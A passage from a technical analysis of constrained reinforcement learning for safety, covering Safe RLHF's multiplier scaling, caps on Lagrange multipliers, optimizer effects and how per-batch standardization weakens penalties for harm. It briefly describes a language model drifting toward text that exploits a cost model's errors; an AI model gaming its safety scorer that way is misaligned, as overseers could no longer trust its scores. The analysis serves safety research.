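The drift penalty has a weight of β/2 for every λ, as if the code had added it after the division. The weight on cost can therefore be at most 2/β times the weight on drift. The published runs used β = 0.1, so the maximum ratio is 20.

| λ | Reward weight ÷ drift weight | Cost weight ÷ drift weight | Drift weight when reward has weight 1 |
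|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 5 |

If the whole penalty were applied to the reward, the penalty's weight after the division would be β/(1+λ), and the cost could outweigh it by any factor as λ grew. At λ = 99, that weight would be only 0.001. The model could then drift far from normal language toward text that the cost model scores as harmless, including text that exploits the cost model's errors. The even split prevents this by limiting the multiplier's influence, which is a defensible tradeoff when the cost model is fallible.

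The bound matters mainly for small differences in cost. If training found the best policy for this objective, ignoring discounting and other terms, a very large λ would multiply the reference model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to exp(−2c/β), where c is the response's cost. With β = 0.1, a cost difference of 0.1 between two responses could change their relative odds by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If the reference model preferred the slightly worse response by 100 to 1, the trained model would still prefer it by about 13.5 to 1. A cost difference of 1 could change the odds by a factor of about 485 million. The limits on average cost in the published runs were 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, which suggests that scores often differed by whole points, so the bound probably had little effect on clearly harmful responses. *Safe RLHF* also replaced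 the reference model with the newly trained model at the start of each round, so the total drift could exceed the limit for one round. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful on the evaluation set and 2.45% after three rounds. Several changes contributed to that drop, including new training prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but it shows that the bound did not prevent a large improvement.

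A second undivided term trains the model on ordinary instruction-and-answer examples so that it keeps its general skills. *Safe RLHF* gave this term a coefficient γ of 8, 2 and 1 in the three rounds, so the coefficient on cost could be at most 0.125, 0.5 and 1 times γ. The two losses have different scales, so these ratios don't measure how strongly each term affects the model, even though they are much lower than 20. The term also uses different prompts, so it doesn't necessarily favor harmful responses.

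*Safe RLHF* compared its learned multiplier with fixed cost weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 5 or more improved one goal too far at the expense of the other, and even 1 and 2 gave worse results than the learned multiplier. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary RLHF penalty with β = 0.1 and no division, the ratio of the cost weight to the drift penalty's weight was 50, 100 and 1,000 at the three highest settings, compared with a maximum of 20 in the learned-multiplier runs. Weaker restraint on drift could then explain part of the damage at those settings. At weights of 1 and 2 the ratios would be 10 and 20, within the range of the learned-multiplier runs, so those two results are better evidence for learning λ.

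### The cap in Safe RLHF's code, and later methods

The multiplier update in *Safe RLHF* has no upper limit on paper. It changes the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + aλJ,

where a is the step size and J is the excess of average cost over the limit. Because λ appears on the right-hand side, growth accelerates. With a = 0.01 and a steady excess of 1, λ takes about 80 updates to rise from 1 to 5 but only about 20 more to pass 99.

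The code has a setting that caps λ. A run script on Hugging Face, which carries the PKU-Alignment team's copyright notice, sets `lambda_max` to 5. It starts λ at 1 with a step size of 0.1, so under the published update rule a steady excess of 1 would bring λ to the cap in nine updates. The script's drift coefficient of 0.01 and γ of 16 differ from the paper's values, and whoever uploaded this copy may have edited it. The script is therefore good evidence that the program accepts a cap, but not that the published models were trained with one. It passes the drift coefficient as a single number, so the even split appears in the paper's equations but not in the script.

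At λ = 5, the weights on reward and cost are 1/6 and 5/6. If the program splits the drift penalty as the paper describes, the weight on cost is about 167 times the weight on drift, and with this drift coefficient the ratio cannot exceed 200. The cap on λ has a more direct effect on the trade-off between cost and reward. Ignoring drift, a harmful answer whose cost score is 2 points above a refusal's still ranks higher overall if its reward score is more than 10 points higher.

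*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text. Like the original, it puts the drift penalty into both reward and cost, divides the two losses by 1+λ, and updates the logarithm of λ by the same uncapped rule. If it also splits the penalty evenly, the ceiling of 2/β still applies.

Other recent papers describe Safe RLHF without the division. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the Lagrangian as r − λ(c − d) and mentions the drift penalty separately. According to its subtitle, its own method uses a fixed penalty, so there is no growing λ for the division to offset. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the original problem as maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence, subject to a limit on cost. In that version, the weight on cost relative to drift is λ/β, which has no upper limit. The published algorithm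 matches it only at λ = 1, where the two halves of the penalty add up to β in the original units. The algorithm restrains drift more strongly than the stated problem does when λ is above 1, and more weakly when λ is below 1. A reader who relied only on the restatement would therefore overestimate the effect of a large λ.

The 2026 paper's method, LARA, keeps the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so it has no policy update to stabilize. The paper also lists three other successors. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which removes the PPO loss that Safe RLHF divides. HC-RLHF requires the cost limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Both of these change the constraint and work with either way of scaling the update.

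## Mathematical analysis: an upper limit on the multiplier

After division by 1+λ, a unit of cost still offsets λ units of reward, however large λ becomes. A multiplier cap Λ limits how much reward a unit of cost can offset, so if Λ is below the required multiplier λ*, exceeding the cost limit can remain worthwhile permanently. Λ and λ* must be compared in the same units, and standardizing the advantages can change those units.

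### The penalty that remains under a cap

In theory, λ takes whatever value makes the Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d), as small as possible. For a given policy this expression is a straight line in λ, so its lowest value between 0 and Λ lies at one end of the interval. If the policy exceeds the limit, the line slopes down and the lowest point is at λ = Λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the lowest point is at λ = 0. One formula covers both cases:

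min over 0 ≤ λ ≤ Λ of [J_R − λ(J_C − d)] = J_R − Λ · max(0, J_C − d).

The capped problem is therefore to maximize reward minus a fixed penalty of Λ for each unit of cost above the limit. This penalty is finite, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a violation. Without the cap, the lowest value for any policy that exceeds the limit would be minus infinity, whatever its reward.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ instead of finding the worst λ for each policy. The two procedures lead to the same value if the agent can mix policies, for example by following one in a quarter of its episodes and another in the rest. Expected rewards and costs are then averaged in the same proportions, so a standard minimax theorem applies. A neural network trained by gradient steps may still fail to reach that value.

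Suppose an agent takes a risky action with probability p, which gives J_R = 10p and J_C = 2p, and the cost limit is d = 0.5. The best policy within the limit has p = 0.25 and earns 2.5. Each extra unit of cost brings 5 units of reward, so λ* = 5.

| Cap Λ | Penalized reward when p is above 0.25 | Best p | Resulting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6p + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 for every p | Anything from 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
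| 6 | 3 − 2p | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With λ capped at 2, the agent maximizes its penalized reward by always taking the risky action, which incurs four times the allowed cost. More training does not help because λ is already at its maximum. With a cap of 6, exceeding the cost limit lowers the penalized reward, so the penalty can still enforce the constraint.

The same comparison works in general. Let J* be the highest reward that any policy earns within the limit, and let a policy that breaks the limit earn R with an excess cost of v. Its penalized reward, R − Λv, is higher than J* only if (R − J*)/v is greater than Λ. This fraction is the extra reward per unit of excess cost, and λ* is its highest value among all policies that break the limit. If Λ is greater than λ*, every such policy has a penalized reward below J*, so the capped problem has the same solution as the constrained one. If Λ equals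 λ*, the constrained solution is still optimal, but a policy that breaks the limit may tie with it. If Λ is less than λ*, some policy that breaks the limit has a higher penalized reward than every policy that respects it.

A cap only slightly above λ* also gives a weak correction. In the example, raising p by 0.1 above the limit lowers the penalized reward by 0.2 with a cap of 6, but by only 0.02 with a cap of 5.1. The agent should avoid the violation in both cases, but noise in the estimated advantages can hide the smaller difference.

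A cap that is too low does not always lead to the worst possible policy. If the reward is 10p − 5p², so that each increase in risk adds less reward than the last, λ* is 3.75. A cap of 2 gives p = 0.6 and a cost of 1.2, which is 2.4 times the limit. This violation is permanent, as in the linear example, but smaller.

A fixed penalty on the excess is easier to set than a fixed penalty on all cost. In the linear example, a weight of 6 on all cost makes the objective 10p − 12p, so the agent never takes the action. With the same weight on the excess alone, the agent chooses p = 0.25, as intended. In theory, overestimating λ* therefore does no harm when the penalty applies only to the excess, but underestimating it does.

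Ramirez and colleagues' cos x problem shows the difference too. No fixed weight on sin x gives the right solution. If sin x is limited to 0.5, however, any weight above √3 (about 1.73) on the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5 gives the right solution, x = 30°. Gradient steps may still miss it. With a weight of 2, a search that starts above about 63° moves toward 90°, where the penalized objective has a second, lower peak.

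### How large the required multiplier can be

A designer who knows one safe policy can calculate a sufficient cap. Suppose this policy earns R_s and its cost is below the limit by an amount ξ, which is its room to spare. Take any policy that earns R with an excess cost of v, and mix the two so that the average cost equals d. The mixture uses the safe policy in a share v/(ξ+v) of episodes and the other policy in the rest. Since it respects the limit, it cannot earn more than J*:

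(v R_s + ξ R)/(ξ + v) ≤ J*.

Rearranging gives

(R − J*)/v ≤ (J* − R_s)/ξ.

The left side is the extra reward per unit of excess cost. This holds for every policy that breaks the limit, so

λ* ≤ (J* − R_s)/ξ.

The bound is the reward that the safe policy forgoes, divided by the amount by which its cost falls below the limit. In the linear example, never taking the risky action forgoes a reward of 2.5 and keeps the cost 0.5 below the limit, so the bound is 5, which equals λ*. With the diminishing reward, the bound is 4.375, slightly above the true value of 3.75.

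The designer usually does not know J* in advance, but can replace it with the highest reward that any policy could earn. In the linear example this reward is 10, which gives a bound of 10/0.5 = 20. A cap of 20 is certain to be high enough, although it is four times λ*.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of at most 1 per step over 1,000 steps and has a cost limit of 25. If standing still earns nothing and has an average cost of 5, the bound is 1,000/(25 − 5) = 50. If standing still had an average cost of 24, the bound would be 1,000. A suitable cap can therefore depend heavily on how close the limit is to the lowest cost the robot can achieve. Like λ*, the bound also grows in proportion to the reward scale.

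The bound is not useful if no policy has a cost strictly below the limit, as when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative. Suppose a robot chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with a reward of 10√a and a cost of 2a. Only a = 0 meets a limit of zero. With the multiplier at a cap of Λ, the best speed is (2.5/Λ)² for any Λ of at least 2.5, which gives 0.25 at a cap of 5 and 0.0025 at a cap of 50. Any finite cap leaves some violation, so there is no finite λ*, but a large cap makes the violation very small.

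*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint of this kind. It requires the agent to avoid every unsafe state, not just keep the average cost low, and trains a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The implementation measures future violations with a cost that cannot fall below zero and requires this cost to be zero, so no policy can bring it below the limit.

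### Why convergence proofs use a cap

Many convergence proofs treat the updates as noisy steps along a smooth path and require both the parameters and the noise to stay bounded. The noise in the policy update grows with λ, because λ multiplies the estimated cost. Clipping λ to an interval satisfies both requirements.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) use a cap in this way in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. One version of their method limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, instead of the average over all outcomes. They keep λ between 0 and λ_max and describe this step as necessary for convergence. In one part of the proof, they bound the variance of the noise by 4(λ_max/(1−α))², where 1−α is the share of outcomes that count as the worst. In a test problem about when to buy goods at a fluctuating price, they set λ_max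 to 5,000 and α to 0.95, which makes this bound 40 billion. Any finite bound is enough for the proof, but one this large does little to steady an actual training run.

Chow and colleagues also handle the case where the cap is too low. If λ converges to within a small tolerance of λ_max, both of their main algorithms double λ_max and continue. In the linear example, a cap of 2 would become 4 and then 8, and λ could then settle at 5. They assume in their proof that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. In the setting of the mixing argument, this makes λ* finite, so a finite number of doublings is enough. If no policy can meet the limit, the doubling never ends.

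Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, also keep λ between 0 and λ_max in their theory, but they don't give a value for λ_max or a rule for choosing it. They prove that training with a finite cap converges to a fixed point, but that point need not meet the cost limit. To prove that the fixed point meets the limit, they let λ_max go to infinity and assume that every local minimum of the cost meets it. If that assumption fails, they write, λ_max "defines the maximal regularization allowed", which describes a bounded penalty. The detailed pseudocode in their appendix only stops λ from falling below zero, so code that followed it exactly would have no cap.

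*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar mismatch. Its convergence proof confines λ to a bounded set, but the printed update only keeps λ from falling below zero. The proof also assumes that every set of points where training could settle satisfies the cost limit. This assumption fails in the linear example with a cap of 2, where training settles at p = 1 and breaks the limit. The proof therefore depends on a sufficiently high cap, but the paper does not give its size.

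Zhang and colleagues show that the multipliers λ can stay bounded without a cap. They assume that the reward is concave in the policy, that the measure of violations is convex, and that each policy update finds the exact optimum. Under these conditions, an update never moves the multipliers farther from any optimal set of multipliers. However, an optimal set may not exist when no policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. The speed example has a concave reward and a convex cost, yet no finite multiplier solves it. Deep reinforcement learning also rarely meets the assumed conditions, so a cap is still a convenient way to guarantee boundedness.

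### When no policy meets the limit

Suppose the agent in the linear example also has an unavoidable cost of 0.6, so that J_C = 0.6 + 2p while the limit stays at 0.5. The excess is then always at least 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by at least 0.01 at every update and grows without bound. Once λ passes 5, the agent gives up all reward and still exceeds the limit.

A cap stops this growth but does not guarantee a good compromise. With the linear reward, a cap of 6 still gives p = 0 and a cap of 4 gives p = 1. With the diminishing reward of 10p − 5p², a cap of 4 gives p = 0.2, a reward of 1.8 and a cost of 1.0. The designer may or may not prefer this to no reward at the minimum cost of 0.6. In every case, Λ sets the trade-off, as an ordinary penalty weight would.

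If the code also divides by 1+λ, a cap of 6 leaves reward with at least one seventh of the total weight, so the agent can keep learning skills that have no effect on cost.

Caps also help when the violation is only temporary. Early in training, an agent may break the limit for a long time because it has not yet learned to behave safely. Suppose λ has climbed to 100 by the time the agent in the original linear example stops taking the risky action. Its cost is now 0.5 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 per update and takes 1,900 updates to return to 5. Throughout that time the penalty is too high and the agent earns nothing. With a cap of 6, the return takes 20 updates. Control engineers call this buildup integral windup and often prevent it by limiting the accumulated value. A cap just above λ* keeps the recovery short, but λ* is uncertain, so a cap meant to be that close could end up below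 it.

A very large multiplier can also indicate that a state is unsafe. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) trains a driving policy for a simulated highway with a separate multiplier for each state. In theory, the best multiplier is zero in safe states, finite on the boundary of safety, and infinite in states where the car cannot satisfy the constraint. In practice, a multiplier is treated as infinite once it passes a chosen threshold. The threshold is used to identify unsafe states rather than to cap the penalty for harm.

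If a single λ stays at its cap, either the cap is too low or the cost limit is unattainable. Doubling the cap, as Chow and colleagues do, helps to distinguish the two. If λ then settles below the new cap and the cost meets the limit, the old cap was too low. If λ keeps reaching each new cap, the limit may be unattainable, or training may have failed to find a policy that meets it.

### Methods that fix the penalty on purpose

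Some algorithms use a fixed penalty on the excess from the start. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes one of them, Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), as using a ReLU penalty. ReLU is the function max(0, x), so the penalty has the same form as the one a cap produces.

A penalty proportional to the excess matches the constrained problem at any weight above λ*, so Ding and colleagues overstate their case when they criticize penalty methods such as P3O for needing very large or infinite weights. Their criticism fits a squared penalty better. In the linear example, with a penalty of (β/2) times the squared excess and no multiplier, the agent settles at an excess of 5/β. The excess is 0.5 for β = 10 and 0.05 for β = 100, and no finite β makes it zero.

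A fixed weight and a learned multiplier with the same cap have the same best policy if the cap exceeds λ*, but they train differently. With a cap of 20 in the linear example, the fixed penalty has no effect below the limit, where the agent gains 10 units of reward per unit of p. Just above the limit, the agent loses 30 units instead, so small errors in the measured cost can reverse the direction of training. A learned multiplier can settle near 5, where the reward and penalty for the risky action balance, and rise toward 20 only if the violation persists.

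IP3O, the method Hazra and colleagues propose, smooths out this sudden change. Above the limit, the penalty is a fixed weight η times the excess. Below it, the agent receives a small bonus for extra safety, which levels off at ηα, where α is a setting. Hazra and colleagues state that any η of at least λ* gives the constrained solution if some policy stays strictly below the limit.

In the linear example, this holds only when η is exactly 5. With η = 6 and α = 0.5, the bonus makes extra caution worthwhile, so the best p is about 0.204 and the reward falls from 2.5 to about 2.04. Hazra and colleagues' separate bound on the worst-case error includes a term that grows with η and α. The shift may be minor in their experiments, which used a cost limit of 25 and an α of 0.5 or 0.1. If reward rises in proportion to cost near the limit, setting η to twice λ* with α = 0.5 lowers the cost by only about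 0.35.

PPO-EAL combines the two approaches by keeping a learned λ and adding a squared penalty with a fixed coefficient β. Ding and colleagues give conditions under which a finite β is enough to recover solutions of the constrained problem, as long as λ is close to its optimal value.

With a squared penalty, a cap on λ does not cap the effective multiplier. This multiplier, the penalty for a further unit of cost, is λ plus β times the excess, so it keeps rising with the excess after λ reaches its maximum. With λ capped at 2 and β = 10, the agent in the linear example settles at an excess of 0.3, where the effective multiplier is 5. Its cost is 0.8, still over the limit of 0.5 but far below the 2.0 it would have without the squared term.

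This benefit requires the code to square the actual excess, J_C − d. The policy update in Ding and colleagues' paper instead squares an estimate of how much the new policy raises the cost compared with the old one. If normalization centers the cost advantages, this estimate starts near zero in every round, even when the agent is far over the limit. The squared term then adds almost no initial push toward safety, so that push has to come from λ.

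Ding and colleagues set β by default to the step size for λ, which is much smaller than the theory suggests. On a walking robot, all the limits held with β at up to 20 times this default, but some were exceeded at higher values. They suggest that a large squared penalty amplifies noise and causes overcorrection. A penalty that is strong enough in theory can therefore perform worse in training.

Zhang and colleagues cap ρ, the coefficient of their squared penalty, to prevent very large gradients, but they do not cap the multipliers. Because ρ is also the step size for the multipliers, the cap limits how quickly a multiplier can rise for a given violation, but the multiplier can still grow without limit if the violation continues.

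### A speed limit that acts as a cap

The Adam optimizer can impose a similar limit without any setting named as a cap. Let g be the excess cost at an update. Adam keeps a running average m of g and a running average s of g². With its usual decay rates, the updates are

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

s ← 0.999s + 0.001g².

Adam changes λ by η m/√s, where η is the step size and m and s are the running averages of g and g², corrected for starting at zero. The floor at 0 applies afterwards. If g is a positive constant, m and √s both equal g, so the change is η regardless of the size of g.

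This is why a steady violation raises λ to about 17.5 over the 500 updates of a default SafePO run, which uses a step size of 0.035. SafePO trains Doggo, a four-legged robot, for 100 million steps instead of 10 million. With the same number of steps per update, λ could reach about 175, only because training is longer.

The figure of 17.5 is an estimate for a steady violation, not a strict maximum. If the excess has been zero for a long time and then jumps, Adam's next step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times η. The exact ceiling is higher. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with decay rates b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.999, no step can exceed

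η(1−b₁)/√((1−b₂)(1−b₁²/b₂)) ≈ 7.3η.

Steps in λ approach this size only if the excess grows by about 11% per update for a very long time. The excess cannot grow that fast for 500 updates if an episode has 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step. If the excess instead rises linearly from zero throughout the run, λ ends near 27.

A violation that shrinks has the opposite effect. Suppose the excess is 500 for the first 50 updates and 5 for the remaining 450. Adam's divisor still includes the early values, so it stays large after the excess falls. λ reaches 1.75 after 50 updates and finishes at only about 2.5. If the excess had been 5 from the start, λ would have finished at 17.5, so the agent with the far worse record receives about a seventh of the penalty. If λ* were 5, that agent would still benefit from breaking the limit at the end of the run. Plain gradient descent with the same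 step size would have raised λ to about 954.

In a real run, changes in λ would also change the excess, so these numbers show only the optimizer's effect and do not predict the result of a particular run.

Plain gradient descent can also be too slow if its step size is very small. In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues limited average motor torque to 25% of its maximum. They started λ at 0 with a step size of 0.0000005 and trained for one million samples. With torque expressed as a fraction of its maximum, it can exceed the limit by at most 0.75, so λ could not have passed 0.375 even if they updated it after every sample. If the excess had stayed at 0.128, the final level in their worst run without a penalty, λ would have reached only 0.064.

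The method still came close to the 25% limit in all six tasks. Three robots finished at or below it, and the other three finished at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. The required multiplier may have been small in these tasks, and the slow rise of λ may explain why some robots ended slightly over the limit.

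## Mathematical analysis: standardizing reward and cost advantages per batch

A multiplier cap of 5 matches a required multiplier of 5 only if both use the same units. When the code divides reward and cost advantages by their standard deviations in each batch, the weight of cost relative to reward depends on those standard deviations as well as on λ. This weight therefore changes as the agent learns, even if λ stays the same.

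### Three effective multipliers

Let μ_R and σ_R be the mean and standard deviation of the reward advantages in a batch, and μ_C and σ_C those of the cost advantages. OmniSafe standardizes the reward advantages and only centers the cost advantages. Before any division by 1+λ, its combined advantage is

(A_R − μ_R)/σ_R − λ(A_C − μ_C) = (1/σ_R) · [(A_R − μ_R) − λσ_R(A_C − μ_C)].

The factor 1/σ_R in front is the same for every action in the batch, so it changes the size of the update but not the trade-off between reward and cost. Inside the brackets, reward has a weight of 1 and cost has a weight of λσ_R, so the effective multiplier is λσ_R.

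FSRL standardizes the reward and cost advantages separately, which gives

(A_R − μ_R)/σ_R − λ(A_C − μ_C)/σ_C = (1/σ_R) · [(A_R − μ_R) − λ(σ_R/σ_C)(A_C − μ_C)].

Here the effective multiplier is λσ_R/σ_C. Code can also form the combined advantage A = A_R − λA_C and standardize the result:

(A − μ_A)/σ_A = (1/σ_A) · [(A_R − μ_R) − λ(A_C − μ_C)].

In this case the effective multiplier is λ. A later division by 1+λ changes none of these results.

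Standardizing the combined advantage has nearly the same effect as dividing it by 1+λ. If the reward and cost advantages are uncorrelated, the combined advantage has standard deviation σ_A = √(σ_R² + λ²σ_C²). With σ_R = σ_C = 1 and λ = 9, σ_A is about 9.06, so the reward weight is about 0.11 and the cost weight is about 0.99. Dividing by 1+λ would give weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In both cases, the cost weight is 9 times the reward weight.

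The order of the steps matters in language-model training too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt and standardizes their scores within that group, so it doesn't need a network to predict the expected score. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) add learned multipliers to GRPO and recommend standardizing each score separately before combining them. Their update formulas agree with the effective multipliers above, but they define an effective weight as the weight on a score after standardizing it. By their definition, separate standardization preserves λ, and standardizing the sum distorts it. In the original units the reverse is true, and they acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective. Preserving the weighting in the original units matters more when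 cost measures something meaningful, such as dollars of damage, than when the scores have an arbitrary scale.

Girgis and colleagues object that standardizing the sum creates a shared denominator, so raising the multiplier on one constraint also changes the weights on reward and on every other constraint. Within one group, the denominator scales all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratios. The objection is stronger across groups, because each group has its own denominator.

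Suppose the responses to one prompt have equal rewards, but half have a cost of 100 and the rest have none. The responses to a second prompt have no cost, but half earn 0.1 more reward than the rest. At λ = 1, the combined scores have a standard deviation of 50 for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second. Standardizing each prompt's scores separately turns every score into +1 or −1. If one change to the model would make the costly responses to the first prompt and the better responses to the second equally more likely, the two signals cancel, although the harm is 1,000 times the gain. The effective multiplier is λ within each prompt, but a unit of cost on the first prompt offsets only 0.001 units of reward on the second.

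The scale of returns can also differ across time steps. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) train a controller for a hybrid vehicle that must end a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery near a target charge. They subtract the penalties from the reward, then standardize the remaining return separately at each step. Returns counted from late in the trip vary less than returns counted from the start, so using a single standard deviation for all steps would shrink the signal at the end, when the vehicle meets or misses the target. Separate standard deviations remove this imbalance. They change how much each step matters relative to the others, but the trade-off between reward and penalty at any one step stays at λ.

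### A cap in changing units

A cap limits the λ in the code, so the cap's value in the original units depends on σ_R and σ_C. The table converts a cap of 2 to the original units for two pairs of standard deviations.

| What the code standardizes | Effective multiplier | Cap of 2 in original units, σ_R = 5 and σ_C = 0.5 | Cap of 2 in original units, σ_R = 0.5 and σ_C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward advantages only | λσ_R | 10 | 1 |
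| Reward and cost advantages separately | λσ_R/σ_C | 20 | 0.5 |
| The combined advantage | λ | 2 | 2 |

If λ* is 5, a cap of 2 is too low when the code standardizes the combined advantage. With either of the other methods, a cap of 2 is high enough when σ_R = 5 and σ_C = 0.5, but too low when σ_R = 0.5 and σ_C = 2.

Both standard deviations can change a lot during one run. σ_C tends to fall as harm becomes rare, which loosens the cap if the code standardizes costs. σ_R can fall as the agent masters the task and most of its actions work about equally well, which tightens the cap. If a run with separate standardization moved from the first pair of values to the second, its cap in original units would fall from 20 to 0.5, even though the configured cap stayed at 2.

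To keep the cap at 20 in original units, a programmer could recompute the limit on λ as 20σ_C/σ_R before each policy update.

Standardizing also helps the designer. If all rewards become ten times larger, λ* and σ_R both do too, so the λ required in the code does not change. Without any balancing, Stooke and colleagues had to scale the settings of their multiplier controller with the reward to keep the learning dynamics the same. When they balanced the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, the same settings gave roughly the same dynamics at every reward scale they tried.

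### How severity drops out

Suppose an action causes harm of size S in a share p of the samples and no harm in the rest. The mean cost is pS and the standard deviation is S√(p(1−p)). The standardized value of a harmful sample is then

(S − pS) / (S√(p(1−p))) = √((1−p)/p).

S cancels, so at p = 0.01 the result is √99, or about 9.95, whether the designer scored the harm at 1 or 1,000.

| Share of harmful samples | Standardized cost of a harmful sample | Standardized cost of a harmless sample |
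|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 1% | 9.95 | −0.10 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | −0.03 |

The result also holds with more than two outcomes. Once the network that predicts costs has adjusted, multiplying every cost by S multiplies both the cost advantages and σ_C by S, so dividing the advantages by σ_C cancels S exactly.

Standardizing the cost shrinks the penalty for each harmful act as harm becomes more common. A harm that occurs in 0.1% of samples gets about three times the standardized cost, per occurrence, of one that occurs in 1%. If the agent causes harm half the time, each harm gets a standardized cost of only 1.

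The shortcut example, with its gain of 0.05 and one accident in a hundred attempts, shows what this means for a cap. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut at half its opportunities, and nothing else affects its reward or cost. The sampled reward is then 0.05 or 0 with equal probability, so σ_R is 0.025. Accidents occur at 0.5% of opportunities, so with a cost of 1 each, σ_C is about 0.0705. Under separate standardization, λ must exceed

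λ*σ_C/σ_R = 5 × 0.0705/0.025 ≈ 14.1

before the updates push the agent away from the shortcut.

If the designer scores each accident at 1,000, λ* falls from 5 to 0.005 and σ_C rises from 0.0705 to 70.5, so the λ the code needs is still 14.1. With a cap of 10, training would keep pushing the agent toward the shortcut no matter how severe the accident was, which is the original failure of a bounded penalty. The size of the gain also cancels, so lowering the reward for the shortcut would not help either.

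OmniSafe's centering does not have this effect. In a batch where 1% of samples are harmful, centering turns a cost of 1 into 0.99 and a cost of 1,000 into 990. For the shortcut, λ must exceed λ*/σ_R, which is 200 if an accident costs 1 and 0.2 if it costs 1,000. A cap of 10 on λ would be too low for the mild accident but high enough for the severe one.

Standardizing the combined advantage also lets severity influence the direction of the update, since the effective multiplier is λ. Severity can't increase the size of the update without limit, because the standardized values have a standard deviation of 1.

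### Samuelson's inequality

Samuelson (1968) proved in *How Deviant Can You Be?* that no member of a collection of N numbers can lie more than √(N−1) standard deviations from the mean, which limits how large a standardized value can be. He pointed out that fewer than 4 billion men were alive, so the limit was about 60,000 and nobody could be a million standard deviations above average in anything.

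The reason is that an extreme value raises the standard deviation used to measure it. Let one number lie a distance z above the mean. The deviations of all N numbers add up to zero, so those of the other N−1 add up to −z. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and is then z²/(N−1). The variance σ² is the average of all N squared deviations, so

Nσ² ≥ z² + z²/(N−1) = z²N/(N−1),

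which gives z ≤ σ√(N−1). A value reaches the limit when all the others are identical, for example when a batch contains one harmful sample and N−1 harmless ones. The formula √((1−p)/p) gives the same answer at p = 1/N.

For a batch of 20,000, the limit is about 141.4. For a minibatch of 64 it is about 7.9, and for a group of eight responses to one prompt it is √7, or about 2.65. If the code divides by N−1 instead of N when it computes the variance, as PyTorch does by default, the limit for a group of eight drops to about 2.47.

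The limit for a small group is close to the bound of 1 that reward clipping imposed on the Atari agents. Suppose seven of eight responses earn no reward and do no harm, and the eighth earns a reward of 10 and does harm of size S. Under separate standardization, the eighth response has reward and cost advantages of 2.65 each, so its combined advantage is 2.65(1−λ). Training encourages it whenever λ is below 1, whether S is 1 or 1,000.

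If the code standardizes the sum instead, the advantage has the same sign as 10 − λS. At λ = 1, the response's advantage is +2.65 if S is 1 and −2.65 if S is 1,000. Training would discourage the severe harm, but no more strongly than a harm with S = 11.

Standardizing the sum also has a drawback in this example. Suppose S is 1,000 and one of the seven harmless responses earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. The severe harm raises the standard deviation of the combined scores to about 327, so the better response scores only 0.003 higher than the other harmless ones after standardization. Standardizing reward and cost separately would keep a difference of about 0.3. A rare severe harm can thus remove nearly all the training signal from other differences within the group.

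A bound on the penalty is less of a problem when the reward has a similar bound. Rownak and colleagues make use of this. After standardizing, they subtract a further penalty, K times the size of the violation, where the code keeps K below a maximum and clips the size of the violation. They prove that the trajectories that meet the target have a higher average advantage than those that miss it if

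K > 2 · (largest standardized advantage) / (smallest violation in the batch).

Samuelson's inequality bounds the right-hand side. In a group of eight, the largest standardized advantage is at most 2.65, so K = 5.3 is enough if every violation is at least 1, measured in multiples of the allowed tolerance. If the smallest violation is 0.1, the guarantee needs K = 53. A finite K can therefore give this guarantee only for violations above a chosen size.

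### Where severity survives

Separate standardization removes the overall scale of the costs in a batch but preserves their proportions. For example, if a batch of 20,000 samples contains 200 light contacts with a cost of 1 each and 20 crashes with a cost of 100 each, the standardized values are about 31.6 for a crash, 0.28 for a contact and −0.03 for a harmless sample. A crash is still 100 times as far from a harmless sample as a contact is.

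If the batch has 200 contacts and nothing worse, each contact receives a penalty of 9.95, about 35 times what it receives when the batch also has crashes. After standardization, the penalty reflects an event's severity only relative to the other events in the same batch.

Small minibatches make such comparisons rare. If contacts occur in 1% of samples and crashes in 0.1%, only about 3% of minibatches of 64 contain both. If a minibatch contains only one harmful event, that event gets a standardized value of 7.9, whether it is a contact or a crash. Standardizing over the whole round of data before splitting it into minibatches would preserve the difference between them, provided the round contained both.

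Girgis and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both use a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, as Safety Gym does by default, so their costs do not distinguish violations by severity. Standardizing these costs therefore removes no information about severity, but it still changes the effective multiplier and the penalty per violation.

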